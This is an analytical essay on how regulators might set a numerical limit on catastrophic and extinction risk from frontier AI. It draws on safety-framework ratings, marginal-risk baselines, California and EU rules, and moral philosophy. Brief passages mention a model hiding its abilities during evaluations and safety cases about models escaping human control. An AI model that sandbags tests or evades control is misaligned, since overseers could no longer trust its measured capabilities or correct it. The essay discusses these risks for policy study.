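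The organization SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk.

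The low scores partly reflect the criteria used. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk-management proposal that calls for an explicit risk tolerance and that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues also graded written commitments rather than what companies do, and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, and the answer doesn't depend on how strictly they grade.

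Most of the companies also leave drastic steps to their own discretion. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions like pausing development, with no clear statement of who makes the final decision. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep developing without breaking that promise, however high it estimates the risk to be.

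A company can also use a safety case to justify going ahead. For AI, safety cases usually argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Even an excellent argument of this kind can leave open how much doubt is tolerable. If reviewers are 99% confident that a model can't escape human control, they need some other basis for deciding whether the remaining 1% is too much.

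### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Several companies measure a model's risk relative to their competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let standards slip across the industry. The companies are using a form of marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes above some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure when AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

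Whether a model meets a risk limit depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% without AI, and 1.5% if terrorists can use company A's model, company B's model or both. A regulator allows each model to add at most 0.1 percentage points. Each model adds 0.5 points and fails if the baseline is a world without AI, but adds nothing and passes if the baseline is a world where the other model is already on sale. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would make no difference, and the risk would stay at 1.5%.

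Risk can also rise one release at a time. If each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the models before it, ten releases can double the yearly risk from 1% to 2% without any company breaking the limit. Fixing the baseline at the original 1% would limit the increase from all ten together to 0.1 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

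Rules in California and the EU both use what is already available as a baseline. California's SB 53 excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The EU Code requires companies to protect their models against theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for a single company, because a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company's open release can remove the requirement for others.

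Measuring extinction risk against what a competitor would do can justify almost any level of risk. Suppose a rival will soon launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and only the first launch matters. A company whose system has a 5% chance could claim that launching first lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. If the forecast about the rival is right, the claim is correct. But a regulator who accepted it would be approving a 5% chance of extinction, and every company that believes it is the most careful could make the same claim. A regulator with authority over both companies could instead stop both launches.

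### The case for a number

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on risk itself. It lets regulators treat different dangers alike, whereas capability thresholds for hacking and for biology might accidentally allow very different numbers of expected deaths. It commits a company before the results are in, when the company has less incentive to judge the risk acceptable. It also lets the company choose the cheapest safeguards that work. They think regulators should ultimately set the limit because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. For now, they would use the limit mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which would then guide release decisions.

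For example, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. The developer expects 200 people a year to seek the model's help with a weapon, and expects its safeguards to stop all but ten. To stay within the limit, the model can give each of those ten at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is the level of ability that would give them that chance. If better safeguards stopped all but one person, the model could give that person about a 1 in 1,000 chance without exceeding the limit.

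Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline an approach in which the number would matter more. Developers would map the ways their AI system could cause harm and estimate the probability and severity of each, and independent experts would audit the work. Regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance when deciding whether to certify the system for use. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave policymakers to set the tolerance.

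Touzet and colleagues also found that all five of the sectors they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. Similarly, aviation regulators don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability. AI developers have trouble offering that kind of guarantee because they train their models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

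### Can anyone measure the risk?

Critics of numerical limits doubt that anyone can estimate risks well enough to tell whether a limit has been met. In the invented example, the developer has to show that an attacker's chance of success is below 1 in 10,000. If it asked 100 volunteers to attempt a harmless version of the task and all of them failed, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 3%. With ten attackers a year, a 3% chance for each would mean a yearly risk of up to 26%. To show directly that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 volunteers, and all of them would have to fail.

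Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by dividing an accident into more common failures and multiplying their probabilities. A developer could likewise divide the attack into five steps and test each with a few dozen people. But the steps are probably not independent. Suppose one attacker in 20 has enough training to complete every step with the model's help, and the other 19 can complete none. The success rate in each test would be 5%, and multiplying the five rates would give about 3 in 10 million, even though the chance that an attacker completes all five steps is 1 in 20.

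Unlike equipment, attackers also adapt. If a safeguard fails against one prompt in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 different prompts has a 63% chance of getting past it, and can then tell others how. A model might also hide its abilities during a test, so the EU Code requires developers to use methods that minimize this risk. A developer knows what its model can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse it.

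A company that needs a low risk estimate may also bias its estimate downward, deliberately or not. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge each step of an attack, so that no one person controls the estimate. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but small errors in the same direction still multiply. If five assessors each underestimate their step by half, the final estimate is 32 times too low.

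The EU Code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on what that is. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, argues that methods from nuclear power and aerospace have limited use for AI because they assume that engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. A general-purpose model can do too many things in too many settings for such a list to be complete.

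Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI companies and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris to discuss the comparison. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an OECD.AI blog post that does not represent the OECD's official view, summarizes their discussion. Participants thought limits like aviation's one in a billion would be hard to set for AI, because the systems are new, change constantly, have many uses and have produced few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

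The reply is a good argument for starting early, but nuclear regulators could use failure data for ordinary parts and the known physics of a reactor, advantages that AI regulators lack. Even so, in 1990 the American commission still considered the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that AI risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

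Poor estimates can still be useful when the risk is far from the limit. If the best available methods put the chance of a catastrophe somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a regulator with a limit of 1 in a million can already tell that the risk is too high. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100 couldn't tell from the same range whether the risk was acceptable. How precise an estimate has to be depends on the limit, which is a reason to discuss the limit before the estimates improve.

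### Extinction as one more case above the line

The California and New York definition of catastrophic risk covers both an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone, although the second is about 160 million times as deadly. If a developer tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of each, the expected deaths would be 0.005 from the smaller incident and 800,000 from extinction. For extinction to carry no more expected deaths than the smaller incident, its probability would have to be below about 1 in 1.6 trillion, even without counting future generations.

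A low threshold is practical because legislators who think extinction is far-fetched can still vote for it, and because a safeguard that stops someone from making a pathogen that would kill 50 people may also stop them from making one that would kill billions. But a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 years might be good enough against the smaller attack and much too weak against the larger one. California's legislature stated that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A longtermist and someone with a person-affecting view could both endorse that principle and still disagree by a factor of many thousands about the scale of the loss from extinction.

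The definition also misses some existential catastrophes, such as people permanently losing control of their future to AI systems without mass deaths, injuries or property damage, or harm that builds up gradually over many incidents too small to qualify individually. The EU Code covers loss of control without requiring any deaths. It also lists irreversibility among the features that help a company recognize a systemic risk, and non-human welfare among the concerns to consider. But its rules on acceptance criteria don't require a stricter limit for irreversible harm.

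Even a numerical limit could contain an unnoticed judgment about future people. Koessler and colleagues observe that counting only harm within 12 months would fit the business year, but that a biological weapon may take longer to develop. A limit with that time frame would not count a death in the thirteenth month, or the lives that extinction would prevent centuries from now.

Because the rules contain no probability, two developers could both comply while holding very different views about the value of the future. With the figures from the first break-even example, a developer that counted only people alive today could set its capability thresholds to keep the risk below 1%, while one that also counted future lives would aim to keep it below 8 in 10 million. Each could publish a framework describing its remaining risk as low, and neither American law would require it to disclose its target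 figure or whose lives it had counted.

California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The required review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

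## Can a regulator choose a number without settling the philosophy?

The cases so far produced very different numbers, and some produced none. They also differ in whose lives they count, how they weigh later welfare and whether they include the benefits of going ahead.

| Case | Number | Who is counted | Weight of later welfare | Benefits included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 a year (British upper limit for the public), 5 in 10 million a year (US, prompt death) | One person living near a plant | Not needed | Not in the number |
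| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | People on board | Not needed | No |
| Radioactive waste | Cancer risk of 1 in 116,000 a year, then 1 in 17,000 after 10,000 years | Whoever lives near the site | Looser later limit, justified by uncertainty | No |
| Colliders (Kent) | 1 in 10^15 a year, or 1 in 10^22 | People alive today, or also a billion years of later lives | Full | No |
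| Duties to all future generations (Tonn) | 1 in 10^20 or lower | Everyone who could live later | Full | No |
| Growth model (Jones) | 4.9% in one central case | Present and later people | Discounted at 2% a year in effect | Yes |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | 97% for now or never, 19% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year | People alive today | No discounting in these figures | Yes |
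| Cost-benefit analysis (Shulman and Thornley) | No limit, but up to $646 million for each one-in-a-million cut in risk | Americans | Discounted at 7% a year | Not those of AI |
| AI laws | None | People harmed in one incident, in the two American laws | No rule | Left to developers |

### Values, benefits and measurement

Much of this spread has nothing to do with the value of the future. Kent's 1 in 10^15 and Bostrom's 97% both count only people alive today, yet they differ by a factor of about 10^15. Bostrom includes the prospect of 1,400 years of life, while Kent leaves benefits out and gets his limit by scaling down a radiation limit. (Kent's limit is also per year, but that explains little of the gap.) The value of the future does account for Kent's step from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22, because he changed only whose lives he counted.

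Other differences come from beliefs about facts. Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times stricter than Jones's at the same curvature, mainly because they assume that people value a year of life far more. Bostrom's figure falls from 97% to 19% when safety research makes steady progress. Thorstad counts every future life in full, but he expects humanity to last only four more centuries if each century carries a 20% risk of extinction.

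Economists can estimate the curvature of the utility function from how people handle their own money, but using that estimate to weigh a rich person's gain against a poor person's loss is a moral choice.

Better evidence could therefore narrow the range a great deal, but research on the technology would not resolve a disagreement about whose lives to count. Two regulators could agree on every fact about the technology in the first break-even example, which would either save 80 million lives or kill all eight billion people alive, and still set different limits. One who counts only living people would set a limit of 1%. One who also counts 100 trillion later lives would set a limit of 8 in 10 million.

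### Agreeing on the rule without the reason

People who disagree about principles often agree about what to do. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how participants in legal disputes settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more particular one. He thought such agreements help keep society stable and let people show each other respect.

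Aviation's limit is an agreement of this kind. A utilitarian, a believer in individual rights and a passenger worried about their own safety can all want new aircraft to crash no more often than old ones. Shulman and Thornley hope for a similar agreement on safety spending, with longtermists and people who care only about the living supporting it for different reasons.

The two regulators can agree about many systems too. Both would stop one with a 5% chance of killing everyone and allow one with a 1 in 10 million chance. But suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000. The first regulator compares 80 million lives saved with 800,000 expected deaths, and approves. The second counts an expected loss of 10 billion lives, nearly all of them in the future, and refuses. Moving from general principles to particular cases doesn't help here, because the regulators disagree about the particular case.

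They may still agree on when to wait. Suppose the technology would save a million lives a year for 80 years, so each year of delay means a million more deaths. For the first regulator, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a million in eight billion, or 1 in 8,000. The second would wait for a much smaller reduction. Both would therefore support a rule that developers keep working on safety as long as each year of work lowers the risk by more than 1 in 8,000. They would disagree only if progress became slower than that.

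If the benefits lasted as long as the future does, the two regulators could arrive at the same limit without either persuading the other.

Current AI laws do the reverse of what Sunstein describes. California's legislators agreed on an abstraction, a "foreseeable and material" risk, and left the particular cases to developers. If a regulator had to approve or reject each system and publish its reasons, a limit might emerge from its decisions, much as legal rules emerge from judgments. But unlike a bad legal precedent, an approval that led to extinction could not be corrected later.

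### Reasons that everyone can accept

An agreement that happens to suit everyone may not last, and it may rest on bargaining power. The philosopher John Rawls wanted an agreement without these weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines public reason as a requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable or acceptable to everyone they are meant to bind.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, started from the fact that free societies always contain conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. His criterion of reciprocity was that, on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, officials should give reasons they think other citizens, as free and equal people, could also reasonably accept. Secular moral doctrines get no special standing under this criterion, so an official who justified a law by the total view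 alone would be doing much the same as one who justified it by scripture.

A limit on the chance that everyone dies is plausibly a matter of basic justice. Citizens of any outlook can accept that the state should protect their lives, so a regulator following Rawls could count the eight billion people alive today and arrive at 1%. Many citizens couldn't accept a much stricter limit that denied them a life-saving technology for the sake of people who might never exist.

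One objection is that leaving 100 trillion possible lives out of the reasons for a limit takes a side, because it has the same effect as adopting a person-affecting view, which gives those lives no value. But Rawls describes citizenship as a relation within a structure that "we enter only by birth". Someone who is never born never becomes a citizen, so nobody owes that person a justification for their absence.

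Critics made a similar complaint about abortion. According to First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel asked what Rawls's rules would leave out of that debate, since people who believe that a fetus is a child could not argue for this in public. This overstates Rawls's restriction, because he let citizens bring in their wider doctrines if they also offered public reasons in due course. But a law that permits abortion does seem to assume a view about the fetus, just as a 1% limit seems to assume one about future people.

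The cases differ because a fetus exists and people disagree about its status, whereas a person who might live in a million years doesn't exist. A defender of Rawls could therefore say that the 1% limit excludes nobody. That is a fair reply for someone who already holds a person-affecting view, but a believer in the total view would reject it. Rawls also writes of cooperation "over generations", and a regulator could take this as a shared reason to want society to continue. That reason would justify some limit below 1%, but it doesn't determine how far below.

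Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, take the objection further, arguing that allowing only shared reasons treats every other consideration as if it had no chance of mattering. They prefer a version of public justification that lets each reasonable person judge a law by all of their own reasons and counts the law as justified if everyone finds it good enough. Many philosophers in this tradition require only that the law be "better than nothing".

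A bar that low doesn't determine a single number, because which limits pass depends on what developers would do without a law. Suppose they would release the technology at a 10% risk of killing everyone. That would cause 800 million expected deaths and save 72 million lives on average, so even people who count only people alive today would prefer a total ban to no law, and every limit from 1% down to zero would pass. If developers would instead release it at a 0.5% risk, the release would cause 40 million expected deaths and save almost 80 million lives, and the same people would prefer no law to a limit that blocked it.

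Barrett and Schmidt consider dismissing the objections of people who deny that the far future matters by calling those people unreasonable. They reject this because serious philosophers hold such views and could well be right. They conclude that governments should have a strong presumption in favor of public justification, but that very high moral stakes can override it. Harm to far-future people is one of their main examples of such stakes. A regulator who accepts this still has to decide how likely it is that it would be a loss if future people never existed.

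### Weighing the views by credence

A regulator who isn't sure which moral view is right can treat that uncertainty like any other and average what is at stake across the views, weighting each view by its credence, meaning the regulator's degree of confidence that it is correct. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine what this method implies for extinction.

They prefer it to following the most credible theory. Suppose a person has 10% credence in one theory and 9% in each of ten slightly different versions of another. Following the first theory could lead the person to do something they are 90% sure is much worse than an available alternative.

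Let c be the credence in the view that counts later lives. For the technology that would save 80 million people, the loss is 8 billion lives on one view and 100 trillion more on the other, so the break-even risk is

p* = 80 million / (80 million + 8 billion + c × 100 trillion)

| Credence that later lives count | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 4 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 7 in 10,000 |
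| 1% | 8 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 8 in a million |
| 100% | 8 in 10 million |

Raising the credence from zero to 1% makes the limit about 125 times stricter, while going from 1% to certainty makes it only about 100 times stricter again.

Greaves and Ord found the same pattern in a different example. In it, humanity will last another million years with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its welfare. On the total view, this sacrifice is 99 times as good as it is bad on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view.

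Critics call this fanaticism, because the view with the largest stakes determines the decision almost regardless of how few people believe it. With 1% credence in that view, the regulator would refuse a technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, even though, on the view the regulator is 99% confident in, the technology would save about 100 lives for every expected death. If 10,000 trillion later lives were possible instead of 100 trillion, 0.01% credence would be enough for it to refuse.

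Greaves and Ord agree that the method sometimes gives absurd results. For example, a tiny credence in a theory on which setting cats on fire is good should not lead anyone to do it, however good it would be on that theory. But they compare the extinction case to insuring a house, which is sensible even though fire is unlikely. Given the state of the debate, they think an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or its close relatives. They add that these views overturn only fairly mild preferences in their examples, which is true of a 0.1% loss of welfare but much less true of a technology that would save 80 million people.

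The result also depends on how one compares the views' units. Greaves and Ord assume in their example that a year of happiness for a living person has the same value on both views. An alternative is to give each view an equal say by making its best and worst outcomes equally far apart. For the 80-million-life technology, the break-even risk is then simply the average of the two limits, weighted by credence:

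0.99 × 0.99% + 0.01 × 0.00008% ≈ 0.98%

A 1% credence in the total view leads to a limit of 0.008% with one method of comparison and 0.98% with another. A drawback of the second method is that adding an option with a more extreme outcome can change the ranking of the existing ones. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare the units at all.

Dividing credence between moral views can also count against survival. Greaves and Ord show that dividing it between several critical-level views is equivalent to holding a single view with the average critical level. Suppose future lives would score 60, and a regulator gives 90% credence to a critical level of 70 and 10% to the total view, whose critical level is zero. The average is 63, so each future life counts as minus 3. With 100 trillion such lives at stake, the calculation would favor extinction.

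### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) sketched a way to keep one moral theory from dominating a decision. Each theory is represented by delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the credence assigned to it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A theory with 1% credence gets 1% of the seats, however high the stakes are according to that theory.

Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. With ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the imaginary delegates don't know that. Because they expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something.

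Suppose the technology has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Ninety-nine delegates count only living people and expect it to save about 72 million lives on balance. The hundredth also counts later lives and wants to block it. If a lottery decided whose view prevailed, this delegate would have a 1% chance of blocking the technology, and the others would expect to lose 720,000 lives on average. They would therefore prefer a safety delay that caused a million deaths but saved 400,000 lives by lowering the risk to 0.095%, for a net loss of 600,000. The hundredth delegate would also prefer the delay, because on that delegate's view it saves 5 billion expected lives, compared with 1 billion from the lottery.

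The parliament would then approve the technology at 12 times the risk that weighing by credence would allow. The minority view gets a concession but no veto. If the parliament were deciding many issues at once, the hundredth delegate could give way on all the others in return for a stricter limit on extinction risk, but that trade isn't available when a regulator decides only about AI risk.

Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament's choices can be cyclical. Suppose a third of the delegates rank a strict limit first, a loose limit second and a ban last. Another third prefer the loose limit, then the ban, then the strict limit. The rest prefer the ban, then the strict limit, then the loose one. Two thirds would then choose the strict limit over the loose one, two thirds would choose the loose limit over the ban, and two thirds would choose the ban over the strict limit. Putting every decision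 to the parliament at once would avoid inconsistent choices, but nobody could work out the result. They also concede that fully specifying the procedure might be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

A regulator also has no credences of its own. Barrett and Schmidt mention three substitutes: the beliefs of a particular person, the range of beliefs a rational person could hold, and the spread of beliefs in the population, which comes close to holding a vote.

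### Putting the limit to the public

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the public should have far more influence over which risks are worth taking. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that a small group's values shaped the field that studies existential risk. Those values are the total view, strong longtermism, and transhumanism, the view that it is good to turn people into beings with longer and richer lives. They point out that, on Bostrom's original definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe because it never became technologically mature.

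Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are rare is only suggestive. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and those who accept the total view must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, but this is weak evidence about who studies extinction today. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can still be correct.

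For a regulator, Cremer and Kemp's criticism matters most in deciding what to limit. Ord wrote that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think about what we want, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. People who want different futures will disagree about which outcomes count as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so they can't agree on how likely that loss is either. It is much clearer what counts as extinction, so Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the ethics of extinction. Scientists could then estimate the risk, and the public could decide how much of it to accept.

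A vote would produce a number, but that number would depend on the voting rule. Suppose 60% of voters want a limit of 1% and 40% want 8 in 10 million. The median voter's choice is 1%, and the average is 0.6%. Averaging the exponents instead, which is arguably fairer for numbers so far apart, gives about 1 in 4,400. If 11% of all voters switched to the stricter limit, the median would become more than 12,000 times stricter. The wording of the question would also affect the result, as it did in Schubert and colleagues' survey about extinction.

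Future people can't vote, although they may have the most to lose. If the 100 trillion could vote, they would outnumber present voters by 12,500 to one and would presumably all vote to exist. But counting their votes assumes that people who may never live have a claim to be heard, which is the point in dispute. A legislature could reserve seats for trustees of future generations, but it would have to decide how many. The trustees could impose the strict limit if they held a majority, but would have only about as much influence as the lone delegate in the moral parliament if they held one seat in a hundred.

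A vote is still worth holding. Citizens have reason to accept a limit they helped to set, even if they would have chosen another, and Shulman and Thornley warned that policies based only on future lives would require sacrifices no electorate would accept. But a fair vote among living people settles who may decide, and the voters still have to judge how much the future matters.

### Rights against being put at risk

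All the methods described so far allow large gains for some people to outweigh a risk to others. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejected this trade-off in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers put each other in danger, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel by road.

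Without such an exception, the right would forbid almost everything, since nearly every action carries a small probability of harm. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how a theory of rights should treat such actions. Requiring everyone's consent to a risk of extinction would also amount to a ban, and small children can't consent.

Hansson's condition doesn't come with a probability, but one can get an upper limit from it by applying the break-even formula to each person separately. Suppose everyone has 40 years left. An AI system would add five years to the lives of a billion people in rich countries and about five weeks (0.1 years) to the lives of the other seven billion. If it might instead kill everyone, the highest risk that leaves each group better off is

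5 / 45 ≈ 11% for the rich

0.1 / 40.1 ≈ 0.25% for everyone else

The average gain is 0.71 years, so a regulator who added up everyone's gains and losses would allow a risk of 1.75%. Under Hansson's condition, the limit can't exceed 0.25%, because above that most people would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit. If anyone gained nothing, the limit would be zero. Sharing the gains equally would raise the limit to 1.75% without making the technology any safer or more useful. A developer who wanted permission for a riskier system would therefore have a reason to spread its benefits.

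This approach also changes who has to justify their actions. Barrett and Schmidt observe that many moral theories require a special justification for coercive laws, and that no plausible theory requires one for the absence of a law. That favors a developer who objects to a limit. If people have a right not to be put at risk, the developer needs a justification too, because releasing the system exposes eight billion people to risk without their consent.

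The 0.25% figure is only a ceiling, because an arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. It also excludes later generations. People who will live near a waste repository could have a right to protection from its radiation, but it is hard to see how extinction could violate the rights of people who never exist. On that point, a regulator who relied on rights alone would set the same limit as one who held a person-affecting view.
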